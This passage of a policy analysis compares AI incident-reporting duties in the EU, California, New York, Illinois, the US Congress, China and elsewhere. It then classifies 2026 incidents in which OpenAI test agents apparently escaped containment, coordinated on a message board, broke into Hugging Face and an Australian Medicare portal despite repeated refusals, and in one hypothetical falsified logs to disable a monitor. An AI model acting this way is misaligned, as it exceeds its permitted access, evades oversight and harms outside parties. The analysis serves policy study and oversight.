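The requirement that the harm arise from "a single incident" also excludes harm that accumulates slowly. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring fault counts as one incident or many. In California, the answer could determine whether a developer must report. If the same fault kills one person in each of 60 separate deployments, a developer could count 60 incidents, none of them catastrophic. In the EU, each death could trigger a report.

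Loss of control has a much lower threshold, since any bodily injury to one person is enough. But SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer would have to decide whether the term covers an agent that ignores one instruction or only an agent that nobody can stop.

Deception is the only category that does not require harm, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that such a clause determines whether an event is reportable before harm occurs. The model must deceive its own developer, so lying to an outside company does not count. An agent that finds an open network connection and uses it has deceived nobody, so that does not count either. The exclusion for evaluations covers only tests meant to elicit deceptive subversion, so an event could still count if a model deceives its developer during a test of its programming skill. The behaviour must also demonstrate materially greater catastrophic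 risk, and someone who works for the developer makes the first judgement on whether it does.

### Deadlines and recipients in California

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority need not be Cal OES.

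SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. Compromised weights and loss of control qualify only once someone has died or been injured, so the warning concerns further casualties. Catastrophic harm qualifies only once the damage has begun. Deception is the only category in which the rule can produce a warning before anybody is harmed. If an agent escaped its operator's control through an ordinary software fault and was about to shut off a hospital's power, SB 53 would not require the developer to call the hospital, though the developer would have every reason to do so and other laws might require it.

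California's SB 53 requires a short form with the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It is quicker to complete than the OECD's form, which has 29 fields, or a report under the European Code, which calls for a root-cause analysis. A developer may amend its report as it learns more. Because the developer must give the reasons the event qualifies, it makes the first legal classification. Cal OES must review the report, but SB 53 does not require it to record a classification of its own that it could later share with another government.

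The reporting system is already running. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal that both developers and members of the public can use. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. Every year it must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports. So few companies train models of this size that a report on one or two incidents may have to omit much of the detail to keep the developer anonymous.

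### New York and Illinois shorten the deadline

The original threshold in New York's RAISE Act was death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. An amendment replaced it before the law took effect. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law applies from 1 January 2027. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law. Under both laws, a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

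New York's deadline is much shorter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

The date a reporting deadline starts from can matter as much as its length. Suppose engineers find signs in the logs on 1 March that a model has deceived its monitors, and they confirm it on 10 March. If those signs already support a reasonable belief, New York's deadline is 4 March. California's 15 days run from discovery, which the developer could date to either day, so its deadline is 16 or 25 March. New York's law puts "or" between its two tests, determination and reasonable belief, so a developer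 might argue that it can wait for a formal determination. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the reasonable-belief test pointless.

New York's duty to report covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for each later one, but only from a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but they do not face these fines.

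Illinois has also added an incident reporting duty through the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which repeats the four categories and requires reports within 72 hours. The act keeps only the "reasonable belief" test, which removes the ambiguity in New York's wording. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* treats the 24-hour notice to a law enforcement or public safety authority as separate from the 72-hour report. On that reading, a developer facing an immediate danger would have to contact three authorities.

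Incident reporting under the Illinois law should begin when the law takes effect, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives as 1 January 2027. One passage in the article could suggest that reporting starts a year later, but the Act's 2028 date applies to the developer's published safety framework and to independent audits, and its section on incidents has no delayed start.

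California, New York and Illinois would each let a developer comply with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, if the state designates the federal rule as equivalent. New York would still require a copy of each report when the developer sends it to the federal authorities. California and Illinois would accept a federal rule under which they received no reports, although Illinois would require independent audits. A federal law could therefore make the federal government the main recipient of reports without changing what counts as an incident.

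### The five reporting duties side by side

| | EU: high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55 and Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | Probably December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | August 2025; August 2027 for older models | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
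| Who must report | Provider of the system | Provider of the model | Developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Must harm have occurred? | Yes | Yes, except perhaps for a breach under the Code | Yes, except for deception | Yes, except for deception | Yes, except for deception |
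| Clock starts | When the provider becomes aware | Under the Code, when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | On discovery | On determination or reasonable belief | On reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
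| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Cal OES; a suitable authority for 24-hour notices | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour notices | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority for 24-hour notices |
| Summary reports | None required | None required | Yearly and anonymised, from January 2027 | Yearly and anonymised, from January 2028 | Yearly and anonymised, by January 2029 |

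The states exempt individual reports from public records requests. The practical rule for a developer active in all three states will be to meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere, since one set of facts can support all the reports. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, which is a fair description of the incident definition, even though the developer has to send its report to different offices.

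### Rights in Europe, catastrophe in the states

The European definition grew out of a law about products and the people they affect. Under it, a discriminatory hiring system and a collapsing power grid can both produce a serious incident. The state laws cover a small set of disasters that an unusually capable model might cause, and their definitions don't include discrimination or privacy violations. Mengesha and colleagues call the state duties "narrower still" than the European ones and say they capture only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. This describes the subject matter correctly, but it makes the security category sound broader than it is, because a breach counts only if it leads to death or injury. It also obscures the low threshold for loss of control, where one minor injury is enough.

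This difference affects how useful a foreign report would be. If the EU eventually receives hundreds of reports about hiring tools and credit decisions, a California official would need a way to find the few that concern frontier models. California might receive only two reports in a year. Both might interest EU officials, but they would show little about how often the same models cause ordinary harm.

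### Near misses and internal use

None of the laws has a general category for near misses. An engineer who stops an agent seconds before it shuts down a power station prevents the outcome that would have made the event a serious incident in the EU. In the three states, the event would be reportable only if the agent had also deceived its developer and the other conditions for reporting deception were met. Luck or a quick reaction can therefore keep an event out of every official record, even when the fault that caused it remains.

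California and New York have a partial substitute for near-miss reporting. They require large frontier developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. A developer might describe a near miss in a summary if it changed the company's estimate of the risk. But one summary can cover a whole quarter, and the laws do not require it to list individual events.

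Internal use is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before release. The state duties clearly cover it. They apply from the moment a developer begins to train a frontier model, the definition of catastrophic risk covers development and storage as well as use, and all three states' report forms must indicate whether the incident involved internal use. EU law is less clear. Article 73 covers systems on the market. Article 55 depends on the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. This supports the members of the European Parliament who say that the Act does not cover testing, although the Commission disagrees. Until this is settled, a developer could plausibly have to report an incident involving an unreleased model to California but not to the EU.

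### Events that only one side would hear about

Some of these differences are only in wording. "Frontier model" and "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" overlap heavily, and a death through loss of control is usually reportable under either label. Other differences affect whether an authority receives any report. The hypothetical events below involve a model above both computing thresholds unless the table gives a lower figure. The EU column assumes that the relevant duty applies and the event has a sufficient link to the EU. The states' column assumes the same for New York.

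| Event | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps a group release a pathogen, and 60 people die | Yes | Yes |
| A recruitment system rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin | Yes | No |
| A chatbot's ordinary replies contribute to one user's suicide | Yes, if the provider finds a likely link | No |
| A malfunction permanently disables a town's waterworks and causes $40 million in damage, but nobody is hurt | Yes | No |
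| A thief copies a model's weights and has not yet used them | Yes for signatories of the Code; otherwise arguable | No |
| A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations escapes control and causes a death | Yes | No, because the model is too small |
| An agent that has escaped control moves a laboratory robot, which bruises a technician | Probably not, because the injury is not serious | Yes |
| During internal use, a model falsifies its logs to disable a monitor, which demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
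| An engineer stops an agent just before it shuts down a power station | No | No, unless the deception category applies |

Most of the events in the table are reportable on one side only, but I did not select them in a way that could show how common each type is.

These gaps matter more than differences in vocabulary when one government wants to inform another. California would have nothing to pass on about the stolen weights, although the EU might want to know at once. The AI Office might never hear of the falsified logs, even though they could reveal a weakness in how a developer monitors all its models.

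Voluntary reports could cover the smaller model in the table, because California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents that involve models below the computing threshold. This encouragement applies only to the four categories of incident, so it excludes the waterworks and the stolen weights.

The state laws also provide for their own revision. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", taking international standards into account, but this requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident". New York's office and the Illinois agency can recommend changes to any part of their laws, including the incident definition, in yearly reports that start in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

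## What do Washington, Beijing and other capitals learn from their own developers?

Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law in the United States specifically requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. California already requires such reports, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027, but the reports go to state offices. If a foreign government asked Washington about an incident at an American developer, Washington might know only what the company had chosen to disclose. China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but its rules concern damage to networks, and an AI model can misbehave badly without damaging a network.

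### Three bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. His office wrote in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the US has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". Two colleagues had just published a broad draft AI law that also contained a reporting duty. Moran believed a separate bill could win bipartisan support and move faster, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters.

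Under the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would have seven days to report once they knew, or reasonably believed, that one of these things had happened:

- a model tried to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems;
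- someone stole the model's weights or made a credible attempt to, or the model tried to copy them out itself;
- the model proved able to give material help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- the model showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up or automate AI research, with serious implications for security or safety;
- one of the above was likely and would have been a serious risk, but only luck or an outsider prevented it.

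The last item is a near-miss clause, which the EU and state laws lack. It would cover the British test in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and the maintainer rejected it, if the code could have done serious damage. The clause does not cover harm that the developer's own safeguards prevented. An engineer who stops an agent at the last second is arguably one of those safeguards, but the agent's attempt to gain access would still be reportable under the first item.

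Moran's bill would also give developers unusually strong protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate or penalise the company. A victim could still sue using information obtained independently. The protection would reduce the conflict Wei and Heim found between learning from incidents and punishing them, because a company would have less to fear from being candid. But a regulator who learned of reckless conduct from a report would need other evidence before taking action against the company, though agencies could still use the report to contain the danger.

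The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, is much broader. It includes audits, a federal register of developers and emergency orders to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) uses the same four categories of critical safety incident as the state laws but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them. Theft of a model's weights would be reportable before anyone used them, and so would a loss of control that hurt nobody. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three of the four categories therefore require no harm, and the reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours.

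A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill therefore probably wouldn't cover the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the bill.

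| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models that the Commerce Secretary designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Operators of systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year |
| Deadline | 7 days; sooner for an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days |
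| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; law enforcement for 24-hour notices | Department of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million a day for each violation; $10 million a day for each violation of an emergency order | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

None of this would settle whether Washington could pass a report to another government. Moran's bill lets the Commerce Secretary share reports with other "agencies", including intelligence agencies, but it uses an existing definition of the word that covers only US federal bodies. An official who wanted to warn an ally might rely on another clause, which preserves the use of reports to prevent a risk to American security or public safety. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section restricts access to personnel with a specific need to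 know and does not mention foreign governments.

Both reporting bills went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lee and Hedlin described them in October as stalled. They will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, but a Republican president can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

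Much of the disagreement is about who should regulate, and only incidentally about reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, was meant to override the California, New York and Illinois laws. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released new text by the end of that month. A reporting duty on its own might avoid this fight, as Moran hoped, but his bill had no co-sponsors when LegiScan recorded it.

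### A pledge and a task force

The executive branch has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 AI chief executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI), which commits developers to identify and fix safety problems. But Lee and Hedlin note that it sets no deadlines and does not require developers to notify a regulator. A company could therefore meet that commitment by fixing a fault without telling anyone.

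The administration seems to want more than that. In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that it adopted its charter that month. It has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due by February 2027. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

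That warning followed news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton cited the case when explaining why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force cannot impose such a duty itself because it has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its charter tells it to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, and its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Companies still have reasons to cooperate. One of the group's vice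 chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate them. Such informal pressure may well produce more reports than the accord does, but developers have no rule for deciding whether an event is serious enough to report.

NIST's work in 2026 could supply part of that rule. In October, NIST and two other agencies issued guidance on "control incidents". The guidance is voluntary, but its definition of these incidents would suit an early-warning system because it does not depend on harm.

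A foreign government's immediate difficulty is knowing whom to contact. Michael is building his system from the defence department, two of the bills would send reports to the Commerce Department, and the third to Homeland Security.

### China's deadlines run in hours

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures in September 2025, and they took effect that November. The rules define an incident as an event that damages a network, an information system or its data and harms the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human action, or a fault in software or hardware. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's servers, the hospital could have to report it regardless of what the agent was trying to do.

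The rules have four grades of severity: general, relatively major, major and particularly major. Operators must report incidents in the top three. A leak of personal data about a million people, or a direct loss of five million yuan (about $700,000), makes an incident "relatively major". The threshold for the top grade is 100 million people or 100 million yuan.

| Whose network suffers the incident | First report goes to | Deadline |
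|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | The authority that supervises its sector, and the police | 1 hour |
| Central party or government body | Its own department's cybersecurity office | 2 hours |
| Any other network operator | The provincial branch of the CAC | 4 hours |

For the two highest grades, the first recipient must alert the national CAC within another half hour for critical infrastructure and within an hour otherwise. The operator must submit a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. Governments would need a similar combination of quick alert and later report to warn one another, and this process is much faster than the one in any of the American bills.

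However, these rules cover a different set of events. The operator of the damaged network has to report, and that operator may not be the company that built the AI model. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a server in Singapore and left the developer's own systems intact, the developer would have no obvious duty under these rules to tell Beijing. The rules also would not cover a model that deceived its developer, or an escape that somebody stopped in time. Those are among the events that another government would most want to hear about.

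China also has a narrower duty for generative AI. Under interim measures from 2023, a company that offers such a service to the public must stop its model from producing illegal content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The measures set no fixed deadline or scale of severity, and they do not cover research models that the public cannot use. They were written to control content, so a report under them might concern a banned political statement rather than loss of control.

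According to Lee and Hedlin, the CAC has recently called for controls on model behaviour, security testing and safeguards against loss of control. This shows that the regulator is aware of the problem, but these measures do not by themselves require developers to report incidents.

Oversight is also split among the CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, and other agencies. China has no specialised central body for AI safety. Lee and Hedlin write that some agencies lack technical skill, while many of the most experienced experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its logs. The Chinese state could order a developer to hand over almost anything, but officials might lack the expertise to know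 what to request.

Many of China's leading models also have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Their developers see little of what happens afterwards. A reporting duty on developers would therefore miss many incidents unless users or victims reported them too.

### Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia

Of these four countries, South Korea comes closest to a mandatory system. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results of their risk management to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can therefore see how a company handles incidents, but the act sets no deadline for reporting an individual one.

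Britain has no law that requires developers to report frontier AI incidents. Developers would most naturally send voluntary reports to the UK AI Security Institute, which already tests the leading models but is not a regulator and cannot require reports. Operators of essential services, such as power and water, must report serious cyber incidents to the regulators of their sectors. A regulator might therefore hear about an incident from the operator it harmed and have to work out for itself that an AI agent was involved.

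Reporting is voluntary in Japan as well. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, but it doesn't require incident reports or set penalties. Japan AISI could give technical advice on a report, and the ministry responsible for the affected sector would probably have to act on it.

Australia has agreed to consider mandatory notification after the intrusion into its Medicare statistics portal. Currently, operators of critical infrastructure must report cyber incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, within 12 hours if the impact is significant. The agency would be an obvious recipient for reports about AI agents too, and a better one than the public mailbox to which OpenAI sent its notice.

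### Does a channel need domestic reporting first?

Lizzi C. Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, argue that these gaps would limit an international channel. Even if both governments sincerely wanted to use it, they would have little to share until their own developers told them more. Lee and Hedlin conclude that domestic reform is more urgent than the details of the channel.

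Lee and Hedlin propose different changes for each country because the weaknesses differ. The US has expertise but little power to compel disclosure. They want it to make its policy for testing frontier models public and binding, or to pass a law such as the FRONTIER Act. They also want outside auditors to have a duty to report what they find, and an industry body or government agency, rather than the company under audit, to choose and pay them. China can compel disclosure but has not combined that power with the expertise. Lee and Hedlin suggest that the CAC set the reporting arrangements and that technical bodies develop and check the evaluations. They also want China to consider a comprehensive review of the government's role, like the one the Super Intelligence Force is conducting in Washington.

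One objection is that governments already learn a good deal without a reporting law. In the US, an executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give officials access to frontier models for 30 days before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre access to their models. Such access can reveal that a model is good at finding security flaws, and a government could pass that warning on before anything goes wrong.

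A month of testing shows what a model can do under the testers' conditions, but it may not reveal incidents, such as an agent's escape from the developer's own test environment in the spring. The American centre is also small for its task. Lee and Hedlin put its yearly budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

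Victims are a second source, and they can know about an incident before the developer does. Sidhu and colleagues write that some incidents, especially those whose effects spread thinly over many people, may be undetectable except through reports by those affected. A reporting duty on developers alone would miss them. Yet victims often see only an incident's visible effects. The visa applications arrived on the State Department's own website, but an incomplete form looks much the same whether a person or an AI agent has filled it in. Officials could learn nothing from the forms about the safety of AI agents until somebody connected them to Anthropic's tests.

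Intelligence agencies might fill some of these gaps. The June order gives the National Security Agency a central role in the voluntary testing scheme, as Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports. Intelligence services could also learn about a foreign developer's accident by spying on it, though how often this happens is not public. Spying would be an awkward basis for a channel, because if Washington warned Beijing about an incident at a Chinese company, it would reveal that it had a source there. It might prefer to keep quiet. Spying also does little to help a government learn about its own developers, which is the information the other side lacks.

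A channel could therefore carry some useful warnings today, particularly about attacks with visible victims, but Lee and Hedlin are right about the rest. The developer is the first to know about stolen weights, near misses and deception during internal use, and often the only one. Under voluntary disclosure, the company decides whether to report them. The task force's complaint about late notification suggests that even a government with great influence over these companies is dissatisfied with this arrangement.

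Governments need not pass reporting laws before setting up a channel. Lee and Hedlin themselves call a channel a small step in the right direction, and negotiating one could speed up reform at home. To take part, each government would have to name an office to answer its counterpart's questions. If that office repeatedly had to admit that it had no information about its own country's developers, its officials would have a strong argument for a reporting law.

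## Which incidents of 2026 would have had to be reported, and to whom?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and in July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI probably had to report the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. It probably did not have to report the Australian intrusion to anyone, and no reporting law in the EU, California or New York would have required it to tell Australia. Neither incident is known to have injured anyone, so both fell outside most of the American definitions of a reportable incident.

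### The Medicare portal

In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending and ran it without the usual safeguards of its public products. On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the federal agency Services Australia. It retrieved both public and non-public data there, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

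The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal holds only aggregate statistics, not individual claims, bank details or medical histories (quoted in Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. The agent did read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and it created a small test file on the server. Investigators also looked into whether it had affected the health institute, a crime statistics office in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria.

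Nobody noticed the intrusion for almost eight weeks. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack and covered old test and training runs. The tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August, Australian time. On 10 September the team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.

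Australian government staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They began to verify it after the weekend, and on 15 September they confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 98 days after it happened.

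Albanese objected to the delay and to OpenAI's use of a public mailbox. He told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern". He said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent, which "didn't accept no for an answer", and that the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he explains that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. That plausibly explains the choice of inbox, which would have suited an ordinary software flaw, but not the 30 days between discovery and notice. OpenAI had a written record by 12 August, so it could have sent a brief notice then and the details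 later. Kwon accepted this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes him telling the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began with an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents got out and looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

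The main intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and credentials for its internal messaging platform, and copied private test material into a public dataset. They had already taken over an application that a customer was running at Modal, another cloud company. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, whose owners it was notifying.

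Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the activity. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and its investigators linked it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its part on 21 July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) says that OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office.

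An internal OpenAI team had already seen part of the problem in late May, when it observed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed the tests. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board or what the agents were using it for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

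### Classification under the OECD's definitions

The Hugging Face attack was an AI incident under the OECD's definition because it harmed a company's property and perhaps its intellectual property rights. It is less clear whether it was a serious incident. The OECD's definition of that term sets no monetary threshold, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the monetary harm as limited. The author considers it an incident but not a serious one. OpenAI's failure to contain the agents was also a serious hazard, because agents with the same abilities could plausibly have disabled a hospital's systems.

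The Medicare intrusion is harder to classify. As far as anyone knows, the files held no personal data, so there was no obvious violation of privacy, and the Australian government said that the system itself was not compromised. Those facts suggest a hazard. But financial loss counts as harm to property, and Australia had to pay for a task force and a forensic investigation. An official who counted that spending would call the intrusion an incident. The author considers it a hazard, because otherwise almost any hazard would become an incident as soon as somebody paid to investigate it.

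An entry in the OECD's news monitor applies the harm test in a similarly strict way. In July 2026 an outage cut off ChatGPT users in several countries. According to the AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), the outage caused no harm as the framework defines it. The OECD does not treat the monitor's labels as its official view, but they suggest that disruption alone will often not count as an incident.

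### Classification under the EU's rules

Article 73 of the AI Act did not apply to either event, because neither agent appears to have been a high-risk system and the main duties for such systems had not yet taken effect. OpenAI's obligations depended on Article 55 and on the Code of Practice, which the company has signed in full.

The Hugging Face incident best fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. It could also count as serious harm to property or, if the private data included personal data about people in the EU, as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

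The main obstacle is that the Act excludes models not yet on the market, and the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. But agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some of the private test material. OpenAI's statements treat Sol separately from the unreleased prototype. The author thinks Sol was on the EU market by then and that its part in the attack was enough to make the event reportable. Herbosch also considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. A breakout involving only unreleased models would be much harder to bring under the Act. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes testing entirely.

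On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the attack, so a first report was due by 25 July under the Code's five-day deadline. OpenAI could have argued that the agents' earlier escapes inside its own network did not start the five-day period, because they had not yet led to the breach.

The AI Office had little power to insist at that point, because until 2 August it could engage with developers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since then it has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Constantin, relaying a Euronews report that her own outlet had not verified, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

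The case that the Medicare intrusion had to be reported in Europe is weaker. The Straits Times describes the model as unreleased, the server was in Australia, and there is no sign that anyone in the EU was harmed. The Code does not explicitly exclude breaches abroad, so someone could still argue that this was a serious cybersecurity breach. On the author's reading, OpenAI did not have to report it. If it did, the first report was due in Brussels by 16 August, five days after discovery.

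OpenAI's dealings with the AI Office leave unclear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages to one another there. OpenAI later filed an incident report, although nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report arrived or under which obligation OpenAI had filed it. The AI Office also knew about what officials call the "RubyGems" incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about the severity it requires.

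A developer unsure whether to report an incident has some reason to do so, because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes this position but adds that nobody yet knows whether it will hold in practice.

### Classification under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

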